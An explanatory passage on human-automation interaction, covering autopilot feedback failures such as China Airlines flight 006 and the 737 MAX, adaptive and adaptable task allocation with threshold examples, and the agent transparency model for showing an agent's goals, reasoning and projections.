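A pilot can know which mode the autopilot is in without knowing that it is about to lose control of the aircraft. The mode label looks the same whether the autopilot is making a slight correction to stay on course or using nearly all the control it has. Researchers call automation "strong but silent" when it has the authority to take important actions but gives its operator little information about them.

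### Norman's case for better feedback

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that poor feedback causes many of the accidents that people blame on too much automation. He compared a captain who hands the flying to an autopilot with one who hands it to a first officer. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot applies more and more correction, and the crew notice only by chance. A first officer would probably remark that he kept having to correct the aircraft and wonder why, which would give the captain an early warning even though she was no longer flying.

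Norman supported this with the example of a fuel leak that a crew had reported to NASA in 1987. The flight engineer was feeding all three engines from one tank when he noticed the level falling in another, and he told the captain. The captain saw only then that the autopilot had turned the control wheel to the right to balance the aircraft, although the wheel had been in plain view of the whole crew. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-enactment, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report.

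Norman also describes a case without automation, in which a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer had not realised, partly because this captain rarely answered his callouts. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

These cases show that automation can leave people unaware just by not reporting its actions, but not that feedback would be enough to keep them aware. Endsley and Kiris's participants had seen the information and still understood it less well when the expert system made the decisions. Feedback supplies missing information, but automating less also gives people a reason to think about it.

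Norman thought the automation of his time could take over from people but could not handle every abnormality or give sensible feedback about it, so designers should make it either more intelligent or less intelligent. He later wrote that automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because the people supervising it became complacent. This idea is close to Endsley's automation conundrum.

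He also explained that designers leave feedback out because the equipment works without it. A designer whose task is to control some function can therefore think the job is finished before anyone has considered what the operator needs to know.

### How an autopilot hid a growing imbalance

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours after leaving Taipei for Los Angeles. The Boeing 747's outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three and then stopped producing thrust. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left. The autopilot could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees and could not use the rudder, which pilots are trained to use when an engine fails.

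The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives these readings from the flight recorder. The percentages are calculated from them.

| Time | Control wheel turned left | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 31% | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 100% | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | 100% | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 96% | 23° right |

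For more than a minute, the aircraft stayed almost level while the autopilot used up its remaining control. The captain was watching the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, but by then the aircraft had banked 64 degrees to the right. It rolled over and fell about 31,000 feet before he regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously hurt.

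The NTSB found that this crew knew about the engine problem and were trying to restart the engine, although Norman described them as unaware of the developing problem. The captain missed the growing correction and then the bank. The investigators blamed his preoccupation with the engine and airspeed and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. They wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

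Better feedback could have shown the captain the autopilot's correction while he still had time to apply left rudder. If the wheel turned at a steady rate between 10:12:40 and 10:13:10, it passed half the autopilot's limit at about 10:12:50. A message at that point, such as "Half of roll control used and rising", would have appeared about 50 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and two minutes before the captain disconnected it.

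The message might not have been enough, since a working instrument already showed the bank right beside the airspeed indicator the pilot was watching. He might have noticed a spoken message even if he missed another visual one. The NTSB thought he would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had disconnected the autopilot when the engine first faltered and flown by hand. The accident therefore supports both Norman's remedy and Endsley's.

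### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down during manual flight if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. False readings from one sensor on each plane triggered MCAS repeatedly during a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

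Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash found that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. An alert that should have shown a disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors was also not working. The pilots did have one cue, because the trim wheels beside them turned whenever MCAS acted, but another function also turned those wheels on ordinary flights. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely. That crew saw the wheels move but had no way of knowing that MCAS was the cause, and they reported that the other function was running in the wrong direction.

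Endsley testified about the crashes to a committee of the US House of Representatives in December 2019. Her testimony, *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, discussed how the aircraft's design and certification had failed to follow human factors standards, according to an HFES summary on Newswise.

A display that named MCAS and showed the disagreement between the sensors would have helped the Lion Air crews identify the fault, but it would not have stopped a single faulty sensor from triggering MCAS repeatedly. Boeing had told airlines how to respond before the Ethiopian flight, and the crew switched off the electric trim as instructed. They then could not turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed the aircraft had reached.

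When the FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing to make the sensor alert work and pilots to train on MCAS. It also required changes to MCAS itself, which now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

### Observable and directable automation

In 2002 Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods argued that automation can work as part of a team only if it is observable and directable.

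Automation is observable if people can readily see what it is doing and where that is leading. Making the data available is not enough. On flight 006, the control wheel accurately displayed the autopilot's correction, but the captain would have had to look at the wheel, remember its earlier position and work out what the change meant. To reduce this effort, Christoffersen and Woods wanted displays to highlight changes, show what is likely to happen next and form patterns that people can read at a glance.

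Automation is directable if people can change what it is doing as the situation changes, rather than only leave it alone or switch it off. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) applies a similar rule to nuclear plants, where operators should be able to redirect the automation or take over all or part of a system. The 737 MAX did not meet this requirement, because the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the pilots' own electric trim.

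### What to report while the automation is coping

O'Hara and colleagues describe automation that keeps the water in a tank at a set level. If the tank leaks, the automation pumps in more water and the level stays normal, so the operators may not know about the leak until the pump can no longer keep up.

Suppose the pump usually supplies 40 litres a minute and can supply at most 100. Because of a leak it is now supplying 70, and this is rising by 2 litres a minute every minute. A level gauge would show nothing wrong. A more informative display would report:

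- **Effort:** "Pump at 70 litres a minute, usually 40."
- **Remaining margin:** "Pump reaches its limit in about 15 minutes." The system calculates this by dividing the spare capacity by the rate of increase, (100 − 70) ÷ 2.
- **Intention:** "At the limit, the pump will stay at full power and the level will fall."
- **Unusual conditions:** "30 litres a minute more going in than coming out, but level steady: possible leak."

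The last message also helps the operators tell whether the fault is in the tank or in the automation. O'Hara and colleagues say operators need to determine this quickly once the level starts to fall.

The system should warn operators before they have to take over, and the designer should time the warning by how long they need to respond. If they take 8 minutes to find and isolate a leak, and the designer allows 2 more for them to notice and understand the warning, it should appear when the pump is supplying 80 litres a minute, 10 minutes before the limit, because an alarm at 100 would come too late.

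The forecast assumes that the leak will keep growing at the same rate. On flight 006, the same calculation at 10:13:10 would have predicted that the autopilot would reach its limit in about 7 seconds, but it took 33. The display should therefore show the trend as well as the countdown, so that operators can see when the rate changes.

Norman thought that any competent programmer could write a monitor for a particular problem, such as an autopilot's growing correction, but that nobody knew how to write one for every problem that might arise. A designer can start with the quantities that the automation controls. For each one, the designer can usually find out how much effort controlling it normally takes and how much the automation has available.

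### When the automation misses the problem

A car cannot warn its driver about a pedestrian it has not detected. Researchers call this a silent failure, because the car continues towards the hazard without prompting the driver to take over. At most, the display can show what the car has detected and its planned path, so that the driver can spot the mistake.

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested this idea in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026). They put 48 drivers in a motion simulator of a level 2 car, which the driver has to supervise. A quarter of the drivers had no added display. The others saw one of three overlays on the road ahead:

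- boxes around the objects the car had detected
- a green line showing the car's path over the next 3 to 5 seconds
- both the boxes and the line

Half the drivers in each group drove by day and half by night. Each driver faced six silent failures, three with a visible hazard and three with a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. In these failures, the overlays left out the hazard's box, showed the planned path running into the hazard, or both.

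Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no overlay (p = 0.002) and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both overlays (p = 0.02). The average rating was 5.2 out of a possible 7. The path alone did not significantly raise awareness in this comparison, but both displays that included it increased trust in the car, which is of doubtful benefit when the car is about to hit someone.

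Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 failures in the published results (85%). With 48 drivers and six failures each, there should have been 288 failures. The overlays had no significant direct effect on success (p = 0.2). Darkness and hidden hazards had more effect, and both made successful takeovers less frequent.

Wang and colleagues argue that the overlays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware. Drivers with overlays reported more awareness, and those who reported more awareness took over successfully more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well give herself a higher score. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the overlays made drivers feel more aware than that they would prevent crashes.

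The boxes could also do harm. A pedestrian the car fails to detect is the kind of uncued object that people tended to miss in Yeh, Wickens and Seagull's experiment. A driver has to see the pedestrian before she can notice that the box is missing. A commuter whose car has marked every pedestrian for a year has much less reason to look for unmarked hazards than the drivers in the simulator, who had practised with a silent failure and then met six more in one drive.

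### Reporting without distracting

The main objection to so much reporting is that it distracts people. Norman accepted that feedback could become a nagging "back-seat driver" and criticised alarms that go off whenever a single reading crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose a cockpit has 50 such alarms and each goes off falsely once in 100 hours. The crew will hear a false alarm every two hours on average. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, there will be 500 false alarms for each real one, and the crew will probably learn to ignore the alarms.

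The lower awareness of drivers who saw both overlays also suggests that two useful displays can be worse together than one alone. O'Hara and colleagues recommend grading messages by importance and letting operators see the overall status at a glance, with more detail available when they want it. For the leaking tank, a designer could divide the information like this:

| When to report | What to include | Example |
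|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Quantities that can drift towards a limit | Pump rate, with its usual value and maximum marked |
| On change | Events that alter what the automation will do or what the operator should expect | "Possible leak" |
| On request | Details that help explain a problem | Flow over the past 24 hours |
| With an alarm | Conditions that require action within a known time | "Ten minutes until the pump reaches its limit" |

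A slow drift needs a message as well as a continuous display, because people easily overlook gradual movement, as the crews did with the control wheel. The message should appear once when the effort becomes unusual and again only if the situation gets worse. If the pump rate hovers around the threshold, the rate should have to return clearly to normal before it can trigger the same message again.

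Designers also need to make clear what an absence of messages means. If a system reports only problems, an operator who sees no messages cannot tell whether everything is normal or the monitor has failed. A continuously updated pump reading, with the time of the last measurement beside it, lets her check the pump and the monitor without being interrupted.

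## Shifting tasks between person and automation during work

The operator may have done nothing but watch for several hours when the message about the leaking tank appears. Some researchers have therefore proposed handing tasks back to her from time to time. In adaptive automation, the system changes its share of the work during operation, while in adaptable automation only the person can change it. Taylor's example of an adaptable system in *What to Automate* (2013) is an autopilot whose level of automation the pilot can adjust at any time. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) use "adaptive" for both kinds in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

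### Why the division of work might change

A fixed division of work between person and automation has to suit both the busiest and the quietest parts of a job. An aid that gets an air traffic controller through the morning rush may leave her with almost nothing to do in the afternoon. Adaptive automation would give her a task back when traffic is light, so that she has to watch the aircraft, think about where they are going and use her skills. It would take the task over again when traffic builds up, freeing her attention for other work. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping people's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much.

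Taking a task away from a busy controller will usually reduce her workload, but it may also leave her knowing less about the aircraft involved. Researchers studying adaptive automation therefore need to measure workload and situation awareness separately in their experiments.

### What can trigger a shift

An adaptive system needs a rule for when to shift a task. The table compares the main kinds of trigger that O'Hara and Higgins and other researchers describe.

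| Trigger | What the system measures | Typical rule | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Events in the task, such as a reactor shutting down | Shift the task when the event occurs | Very short | Shifts the task whether or not this operator needs it |
| Performance | Speed and accuracy on a task | Add automation when the score falls below a set level | Help comes only after performance has dropped | Misses a person who is coping, but only just |
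| Physiological signal | Brain activity, heartbeat or eye movements | Shift the task when the signal crosses a threshold | Seconds | Reacts to speech or emotion as if it were workload |
| Operator model | Current tasks and events, and how people have behaved in similar situations | Shift the task when the model predicts overload or inattention | None, if the prediction comes early enough | Wrong about people who differ from the model |
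| Combination | Two or more of these | Shift the task when either signal, or both, cross a threshold | Depends on the signals and the rule | Depends on the rule |

An event can shift tasks from automation to people as well as from people to automation. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a system can carry out normal operations automatically, but it switches to manual operation if the reactor shuts down suddenly. This presumably keeps the automation from acting in conditions it was not built for, but it also gives the operators more to do when they are already busy.

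A system that shifts tasks in response to physiological signals has to collect enough data to tell a real change from noise. In an experiment described below, the system calculated an index of brain activity from the previous 20 seconds of data and updated it every two seconds. Ten seconds after a sudden change in brain activity, half the data in the index would still be from before the change.

Combining signals can make the trigger for shifting tasks more reliable, but the designer has to choose which error to reduce. Suppose a performance score and a heart-rate measure each detect 80% of overloads and give a false alarm in 10% of normal periods, and their errors are independent. If either signal can trigger a shift, the system catches 96% of overloads but shifts tasks unnecessarily in 19% of normal periods. If both signals are required, unnecessary shifts fall to 1%, but the system catches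 only 64% of overloads. Because both signals come from the same person, their errors probably overlap, so combining them would help less than these figures suggest.

### Using separate thresholds to turn automation on and off

A trigger can also make control switch back and forth. O'Hara and Higgins warn that if a measure crosses a threshold every few seconds, the division of work will change just as often. The automation can cause this itself, because taking over a task lowers the workload that triggered the takeover.

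Suppose a system scores a drone operator's workload from 0 to 100 at the end of each minute. Planning the drones' routes accounts for 15 points of her score. With a single threshold of 70, the automation plans the routes for the next minute if her score is 70 or more, and she plans them if it is lower. With separate thresholds, the automation takes over at 70 and keeps the task until her score falls below 50. The table shows what happens during a busy period.

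| Minute | Score if she did everything | Single threshold: who plans, and her score | Separate thresholds: who plans, and her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Operator, 64 | Operator, 64 |
| 2 | 72 | Operator, 72 | Operator, 72 |
| 3 | 76 | Automation, 61 | Automation, 61 |
| 4 | 78 | Operator, 78 | Automation, 63 |
| 5 | 76 | Automation, 61 | Automation, 61 |
| 6 | 74 | Operator, 74 | Automation, 59 |
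| 7 | 66 | Automation, 51 | Automation, 51 |
| 8 | 58 | Operator, 58 | Automation, 43 |
| 9 | 55 | Operator, 55 | Operator, 55 |

The task passes between the operator and the automation six times with the single threshold and twice with separate thresholds. With the single threshold, the operator also has to plan the routes during the busiest minute.

The gap between the thresholds should be at least as large as the drop in the workload score when the automation takes over, which is 15 points here. If the automation gave the task back at 60 instead of 50, control would still switch back and forth at a steady workload of 72. The automation would take over, the score would fall to 57, the operator would get the task back, and the score would return to 72. The designer should also add a margin for random variation in the score.

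However, a wide gap can leave the operator out of the loop. In this example, she gets the task back only when her workload score without help would be below 65. If that score peaks once and then settles at 66, the automation keeps the task for the rest of the shift. The designer could prevent this with a time limit, after which the system offers her the task at the next quiet moment.

### Whether a period of manual work restores awareness

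In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether doing an automated task by hand for ten minutes would make people better at monitoring it. In three 30-minute sessions, participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated engine-status task. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people took it over only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

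During the first 40 minutes with automation, all groups were poor at detecting its failures. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the task was automated again.

This is good evidence that a short period of manual work can improve monitoring, but it does not show why. Doing the task may have improved people's understanding of the engines, or the interruption may only have reminded them to check the display. The experiment measured how well people detected failures, which depends on awareness but is not a direct measure of it.

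A timetable may be enough to get this benefit, since the group that all took over at the same time also improved. When O'Hara and Higgins visited the reactor designer NuScale in 2016, the company was similarly planning to have operators periodically do normally automated tasks by hand, but to maintain their skills.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, tested the level of automation and the schedule of manual work together. Participants monitored a gauge while performing a control task that was automated for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time and manual otherwise. The researchers compared low, intermediate and high levels of automation, along with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment,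 reports thirty participants and lists five levels, from batch processing to full automation.

The level and the schedule affected different things:

- **Situation awareness** depended mainly on the level of automation and was higher at intermediate levels.
- **Performance on the main task** also depended mainly on the level, but was best with low-level automation.
- **Perceived workload** depended mainly on the schedule.
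- **Gauge monitoring** also depended mainly on the schedule, and improved when the main task was automated for more of the time.

These results do not fit well with the idea that alternating between manual and automated work restores awareness. What the automation did affected people's awareness more than how often they got the task back. One possible explanation is that all three mixed schedules included more than enough manual work. Even the most automated one left 40% of the time for it, and Parasuraman and his colleagues had found a benefit from only ten minutes of manual work in ninety.

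Combining the best level of automation with the best schedule did not produce the best results, so a designer cannot choose the two separately. In the original experiment, intermediate levels improved awareness but did not improve performance or lower workload. Later summaries can make the findings sound simpler. For example, Johnson (2025) writes that intermediate levels and adaptive automation improved performance and supported awareness.

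### Whether shifts should follow the operator's state

Kaber and Endsley's schedules did not adjust to how each participant was coping. A trigger based on brain activity can, but it is worth using only if the shifts it triggers work better than the same number of shifts at other times. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tested this with students doing flight-related tasks.

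Electrodes on each participant's scalp recorded electrical activity (EEG) in three frequency bands, theta, alpha and beta, of which beta is the fastest. The system calculated an engagement index, 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta), with higher values indicating more engagement. It compared the index with the participant's average from a practice session and switched a tracking task between manual and automatic to keep engagement steady. Participants also managed fuel and watched for failures in another automated system.

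Each participant in a control group received the same sequence of shifts as someone in the EEG group, regardless of their own brain activity. Any difference between these groups would therefore come from the timing of the shifts.

In a second experiment, participants pressed a key when they wanted the system to do the tracking for 10 seconds. This experiment also had a matched control group. The analysis included 36 people in each experiment.

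The researchers measured awareness by blanking the screen after each 15-minute trial and asking participants for the current values of five displays. They measured workload with a questionnaire at the end.

| Average result | EEG trigger | Its control group | Key press | Its control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display values correct | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload score | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
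| Fuel-management error (lower is better) | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |

The EEG trigger made no significant overall difference to performance, awareness or workload compared with its control group. It did seem to help people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation. These people had the poorest awareness in the control group, but did about as well as everyone else in the EEG group (p = 0.015 for the interaction). This result needs repeating, because there were only about nine people in each combination of group and complacency level. The questions used to measure awareness also covered only level 1 of situation awareness, because a participant could report an oil pressure correctly without knowing what it meant.

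People who pressed a key reported a higher workload than their control group (p = 0.016) and managed the fuel less well (p = 0.002). They also reported a higher workload than the EEG group (p = 0.006), but awareness did not differ significantly between the two groups. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to ask for help had become an extra task.

Other experiments also give mixed results for awareness. In one by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), students supervised aerial and ground vehicles with no automation, with constant help in recognising targets, or with adaptive help that came on when they were missing changes on a map. They noticed the most changes and reported the lowest workload with adaptive help. Their awareness was better with either kind of help than with none, but the two kinds did not differ significantly. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) found that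 adaptive help improved awareness compared with constant help, but did not improve target detection.

O'Hara and Higgins concluded from their review that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They also faulted several of the studies for comparing adaptive automation only with manual work. In one of these, performance improved by 50% when physiological signals triggered the aid, but an aid that was always on might have done as well. As in the research on levels of automation, most of the participants were students or other non-professionals.

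### How shifts can make automation harder to follow

Adaptive automation supports Endsley's principle of keeping people in the loop but conflicts with her advice on modes. Every shift changes what the operator has to do, so it is a mode change that the operator has to notice, and may not expect if the system decides when to shift. In the hypothetical car with four modes, only the driver could increase the automation's share of the work. With a workload trigger, the system increases the automation's share itself, and does so when the operator has the least attention to spare for noticing the change.

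Shifts can also interrupt people at a bad time. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) in which higher levels of automation helped people supervising a ground vehicle, whether they were busy or not. However, the switching in adaptive automation made performance worse when they were busy, which the researchers attributed to distraction.

How often a task shifts between person and automation can also affect performance. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that cycle length significantly affected tracking. A designer should therefore test the minimum time between shifts as well as the thresholds.

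A more basic problem with using workload to trigger automation is that the operator practices the task in quiet periods but stops doing it in busy ones. A controller might guide aircraft manually all afternoon, then turn them over to the automation just as a storm makes their routes hard to predict. If the automation fails during the storm, she has to take over a situation she has not been following.

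The designer can reduce this risk by choosing which part of the work to shift. In an air traffic control experiment by Kaber and colleagues (2005), people performed better when adaptive automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. This fits Endsley's advice to automate routine actions before judgement. In the storm, the automation could send routine messages to the aircraft while the controller continued to choose routes.

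Recent research for the US Army has focused on handoffs of control between pilots and automation. A literature review from USAARL, the army's aeromedical research laboratory, stresses that pilots need to stay aware of the situation during handoffs, and recommends showing them what the system is doing and will soon do. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, examine how handoffs and transparency affect workload, situation awareness and trust.

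A good handoff to the drone operator might begin with a message such as "Workload low. Route planning returns to you in 30 seconds." The display would then show the current routes and any changes the automation had made while in control. She could postpone the handoff if she was busy.

### Letting the operator decide

Adaptable automation avoids unexpected shifts because the operator requests each one. She may also have information that the system lacks. In an example from O'Hara and Higgins, an operator knows that equipment is about to return from maintenance and may therefore want to carry out the next steps herself.

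An experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012) supports letting operators choose when to change the level of automation. Students supervised several autonomous vehicles and either requested changes themselves or had the system make them based on their performance. Those who requested changes performed better and were more confident, but also had a higher workload.

Bailey and colleagues found the same increase in workload but no improvement in performance. One reason may be that each key press gave the participant only a 10-second rest. If deciding to press the key took 2 seconds of attention, that would use up a fifth of the rest. Most participants used the automation only about 7% of the time. Those who used it more tracked less accurately. Bailey and colleagues blamed the extra work of asking for help, but people who were already struggling may have asked more often.

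Operators may also fail to ask for a task to be shifted when they need it. An overloaded person may have no time to request help, and a bored one may not realise that she has lost track of the situation. Making the controls easier to use helps less with the second problem, because people judge their own awareness badly.

### Delegating with preset plays

A designer can reduce the effort of making requests by letting the operator delegate a whole sequence of actions at once. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman compared this to a sports team whose captain calls a play that everyone has practised, and the players work out the details as they carry it out.

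Suppose the wildfire operator wants to know whether anyone is still in the village. With a play called "search area", the process might work like this:

1. She selects the play and draws a boundary around the village.
2. She adds any limits that matter, such as a minimum height or a drone that must stay where it is.
3. The software chooses the drones, plans their routes and shows her the result.
4. She starts the play, changes part of it or cancels it.
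5. While it runs, the display shows which streets the drones have searched. She can take over one drone without stopping the others.

If an operator takes 20 seconds to set up a play that then runs for ten minutes, she spends about 3% of the total time on setup.

Shaw and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2010, in an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins summarise. Students controlled three drones that searched for hostile targets. One group did everything by hand. Another could choose between manual control and scripts that carried out tasks such as targeting. A third could also choose fully autonomous operation, though they still had to approve each weapon launch. People with more options performed much better.

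The experiment also included an unexpected event that the automation could not handle. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they dealt with it, but people used their options sensibly, taking manual control of the affected part of the task and increasing the automation of the rest. A workload trigger would have had difficulty doing this, because it would have detected that they were busy but not which task needed their judgement.

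O'Hara and Higgins point out that the comparison does not show whether people benefited from being able to choose or just from having more automation. A group with the scripts always switched on would have helped separate the two effects.

The operator can lose track of a play once it is running, as she can with a long queue of tasks. A play should therefore have points where it pauses or prompts her to confirm that the goal still applies. NuScale planned to divide reactor start-up this way, with operators checking the result of each automated sequence before starting the next.

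Preset plays also cannot cover every situation. Operators can train with them and learn what to expect, but a play designed for a forest fire may work badly for a village fire. Letting operators build their own plays would solve that problem, but it would take more work and make the results less predictable. They could do most of this work before a shift, when they have time to try the play in a simulator.

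### Choosing who starts each shift

O'Hara and Higgins found in 2020 that systems in the nuclear industry all relied on operators' commands to shift tasks between person and automation, and they did not expect other triggers in the near future. Relying on commands is a reasonable default when operators have time to give them and the evidence for automatic triggers comes largely from studies of students.

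An automatic trigger is most justified when a person cannot respond in time. Itoh and Inagaki (2014) compared three ways of helping drivers who were about to steer into another vehicle: a warning, a stiffer steering wheel, and automation that took over the steering. Taking over was the most effective, although drivers liked it least. A trigger is also easier to choose for this task than for general overload, because the car can directly measure the distance to the other vehicle.

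Between these cases, the system can suggest a shift and let the operator decide. If the drone operator's workload passes 70, the software could offer to plan the routes, and she could accept with one key press. If she has done no planning for an hour and the fire is quiet, it could offer the task back. She might refuse that offer every time, since watching is easier than planning. For tasks she must be ready to perform in an emergency, her employer should schedule regular manual work instead of leaving it to her.

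## Specifying what an agent should show about itself

When software offers to take over a task, the operator has to decide whether to accept. Under Endsley's principle of transparency, the operator should be able to see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, but the principle does not specify which items to display. Researchers have since written more detailed specifications, mostly for agents, which are programs or robots that pursue goals and choose their own actions as circumstances change.

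### The agent transparency model

The US Army Research Laboratory published one such specification in 2014. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted what an agent should show into three levels:

- **Goals and actions (level 1):** the agent's current state, what it is trying to achieve and what it proposes to do.
- **Reasoning (level 2):** why it chose that plan, including the constraints it had to satisfy and the conditions that favoured the plan.
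- **Projections (level 3):** what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

The model builds on Endsley's theory and on a framework from AI research that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions. It also builds on the engineer John Lee's proposal that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance, along with the history of all three.

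Chen and colleagues wanted operators to accept the agent's correct proposals and override its wrong ones. They did not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. An operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

They also collected ideas for showing each level. One prototype drew a proposed route as a dashed line, which became solid when the operator approved it. Another design used larger icons for vehicles that could reach a target sooner, and varied the icons' opacity to show how well each vehicle was equipped for the job. The operator could then see at a glance why the agent had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

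### How closely the levels match Endsley's

| Level of agent transparency | Nearest level of situation awareness | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and actions | Perception | A plan is about the future, so reading it already involves some projection |
| Reasoning | Understanding | An operator can know why the agent chose a plan without knowing what the plan means for her own goals |
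| Projections | Projection | The model puts uncertainty here, but an operator can also be unsure of the data or of what they mean |

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the whole situation, while the levels of agent transparency describe what a display shows about one agent. If a route planner has no data on a bridge, an operator could read everything the planner shows and still not know that the bridge has collapsed.

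Chen's levels also differ from Endsley's in that they do not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its expected result. A single kind of information can also support more than one level of awareness. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which adding a robot's projections to its display improved people's understanding of its reasoning.

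Some items could go at more than one level. The 2014 report, for example, lists an agent's past performance under both reasoning and projections. A designer can put it at either level, so two experiments on "level 2" displays may have shown people quite different things.

### A route planner's display at each level

Suppose a dispatcher at a wildfire has to get a water truck to North Camp by 15:00. It is now 14:00, and the truck can leave at 14:05. The valley road is 25 km long and takes 25 minutes. The ridge road is 36 km long and usually takes about 45 minutes. A route-planning agent proposes the ridge road because someone has reported smoke in the valley.

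A designer could specify three versions of the display. Each version keeps the content of the one above it.

| Version | Content added |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | **Truck 4:** at depot, loaded, fuel for 200 km<br>**Goal:** North Camp by 15:00<br>**Proposal:** leave at 14:05 by the ridge road, 36 km<br>**Status:** waiting for your approval<br>**Map:** the truck's position and a dashed line along the ridge road |
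| Levels 1 and 2 | **Reason:** smoke on the valley road, reported at 13:20 (40 minutes ago)<br>**Rule applied:** avoid roads with smoke reported in the past 2 hours<br>**Cost of detour:** 20 minutes<br>**Not considered:** traffic (no data) |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | **Ridge road:** arrive at 14:50, probably between 14:40 and 15:05<br>**Chance of being on time:** 80% (32 of the last 40 trips took 55 minutes or less)<br>**Valley road:** arrive at 14:30 if clear, or 15:10 if smoke forces the truck to turn back |

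The 15:10 estimate assumes that the truck meets smoke after 10 km. The truck would then spend 10 minutes driving to the smoke, 10 minutes driving back and 45 minutes on the ridge road.

With the level 1 display, the dispatcher can catch a wrong destination but has no reason to question the detour. Suppose a crew has just told her by radio that the smoke has lifted. The second display shows her that the agent is relying on an older report. The third also helps her decide whether to change the route. It shows a 20% chance that the truck will arrive late by the ridge road, so the valley road is more likely to meet the deadline if she thinks the chance of smoke blocking it is below 20%. She would still have to consider the danger to the driver.

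A dispatcher who saw only the proposal and the projections for the ridge road might well approve the proposal, since 14:50 is early enough, but she would not learn about the old smoke report. Leaving out the reasoning is therefore safest when the operator is unlikely to know anything that would change it.

The wording of the smoke report matters too. In one experiment in the 2018 paper, an agent recommending a new route displayed messages such as "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". This meant that the report was an hour old, but a reader could easily think the fog would last an hour. The route planner's display avoids this by giving both the time of the report and its age.

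Chen and colleagues found no agreement on the best way to show uncertainty, but they suggested using ranges and graphics because people often misread numerical probabilities. The designer could show the range of arrival times on a timeline, as in the thunderstorm example, and give the 80% figure only on request.

Uncertainty also affects more than the arrival time. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by a US expert committee, follows Endsley and Jones in separating four kinds of uncertainty. In this example, the smoke report may be out of date (data), the smoke may be too thin to stop a truck (comprehension), the climb may take longer than predicted (projection), and the chosen route may not get the water there in time (decision). Under this scheme, even the level 1 display should show the report's age beside the smoke symbol on the map.

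### Letting the operator correct the agent

The 2018 revision of the transparency model added communication from the person to the agent. The operator should be able to correct each part of what the agent shows by changing its goal, telling it to ignore a constraint, or giving it information that affects its predictions.

In the example, the dispatcher marks the valley road as clear. The agent recalculates, and the display changes to "Valley road marked clear by dispatcher at 14:02. New proposal: valley road, arrive at 14:30." She can now check that the agent has used her correction.

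In the revised model, the three components also affect one another. A new plan brings different constraints and a different expected outcome, and a wrong prediction can lead the agent to plan again. The display should therefore update all three parts together. If the truck falls behind schedule and the agent changes its route, the display should replace the old reason along with the old plan.

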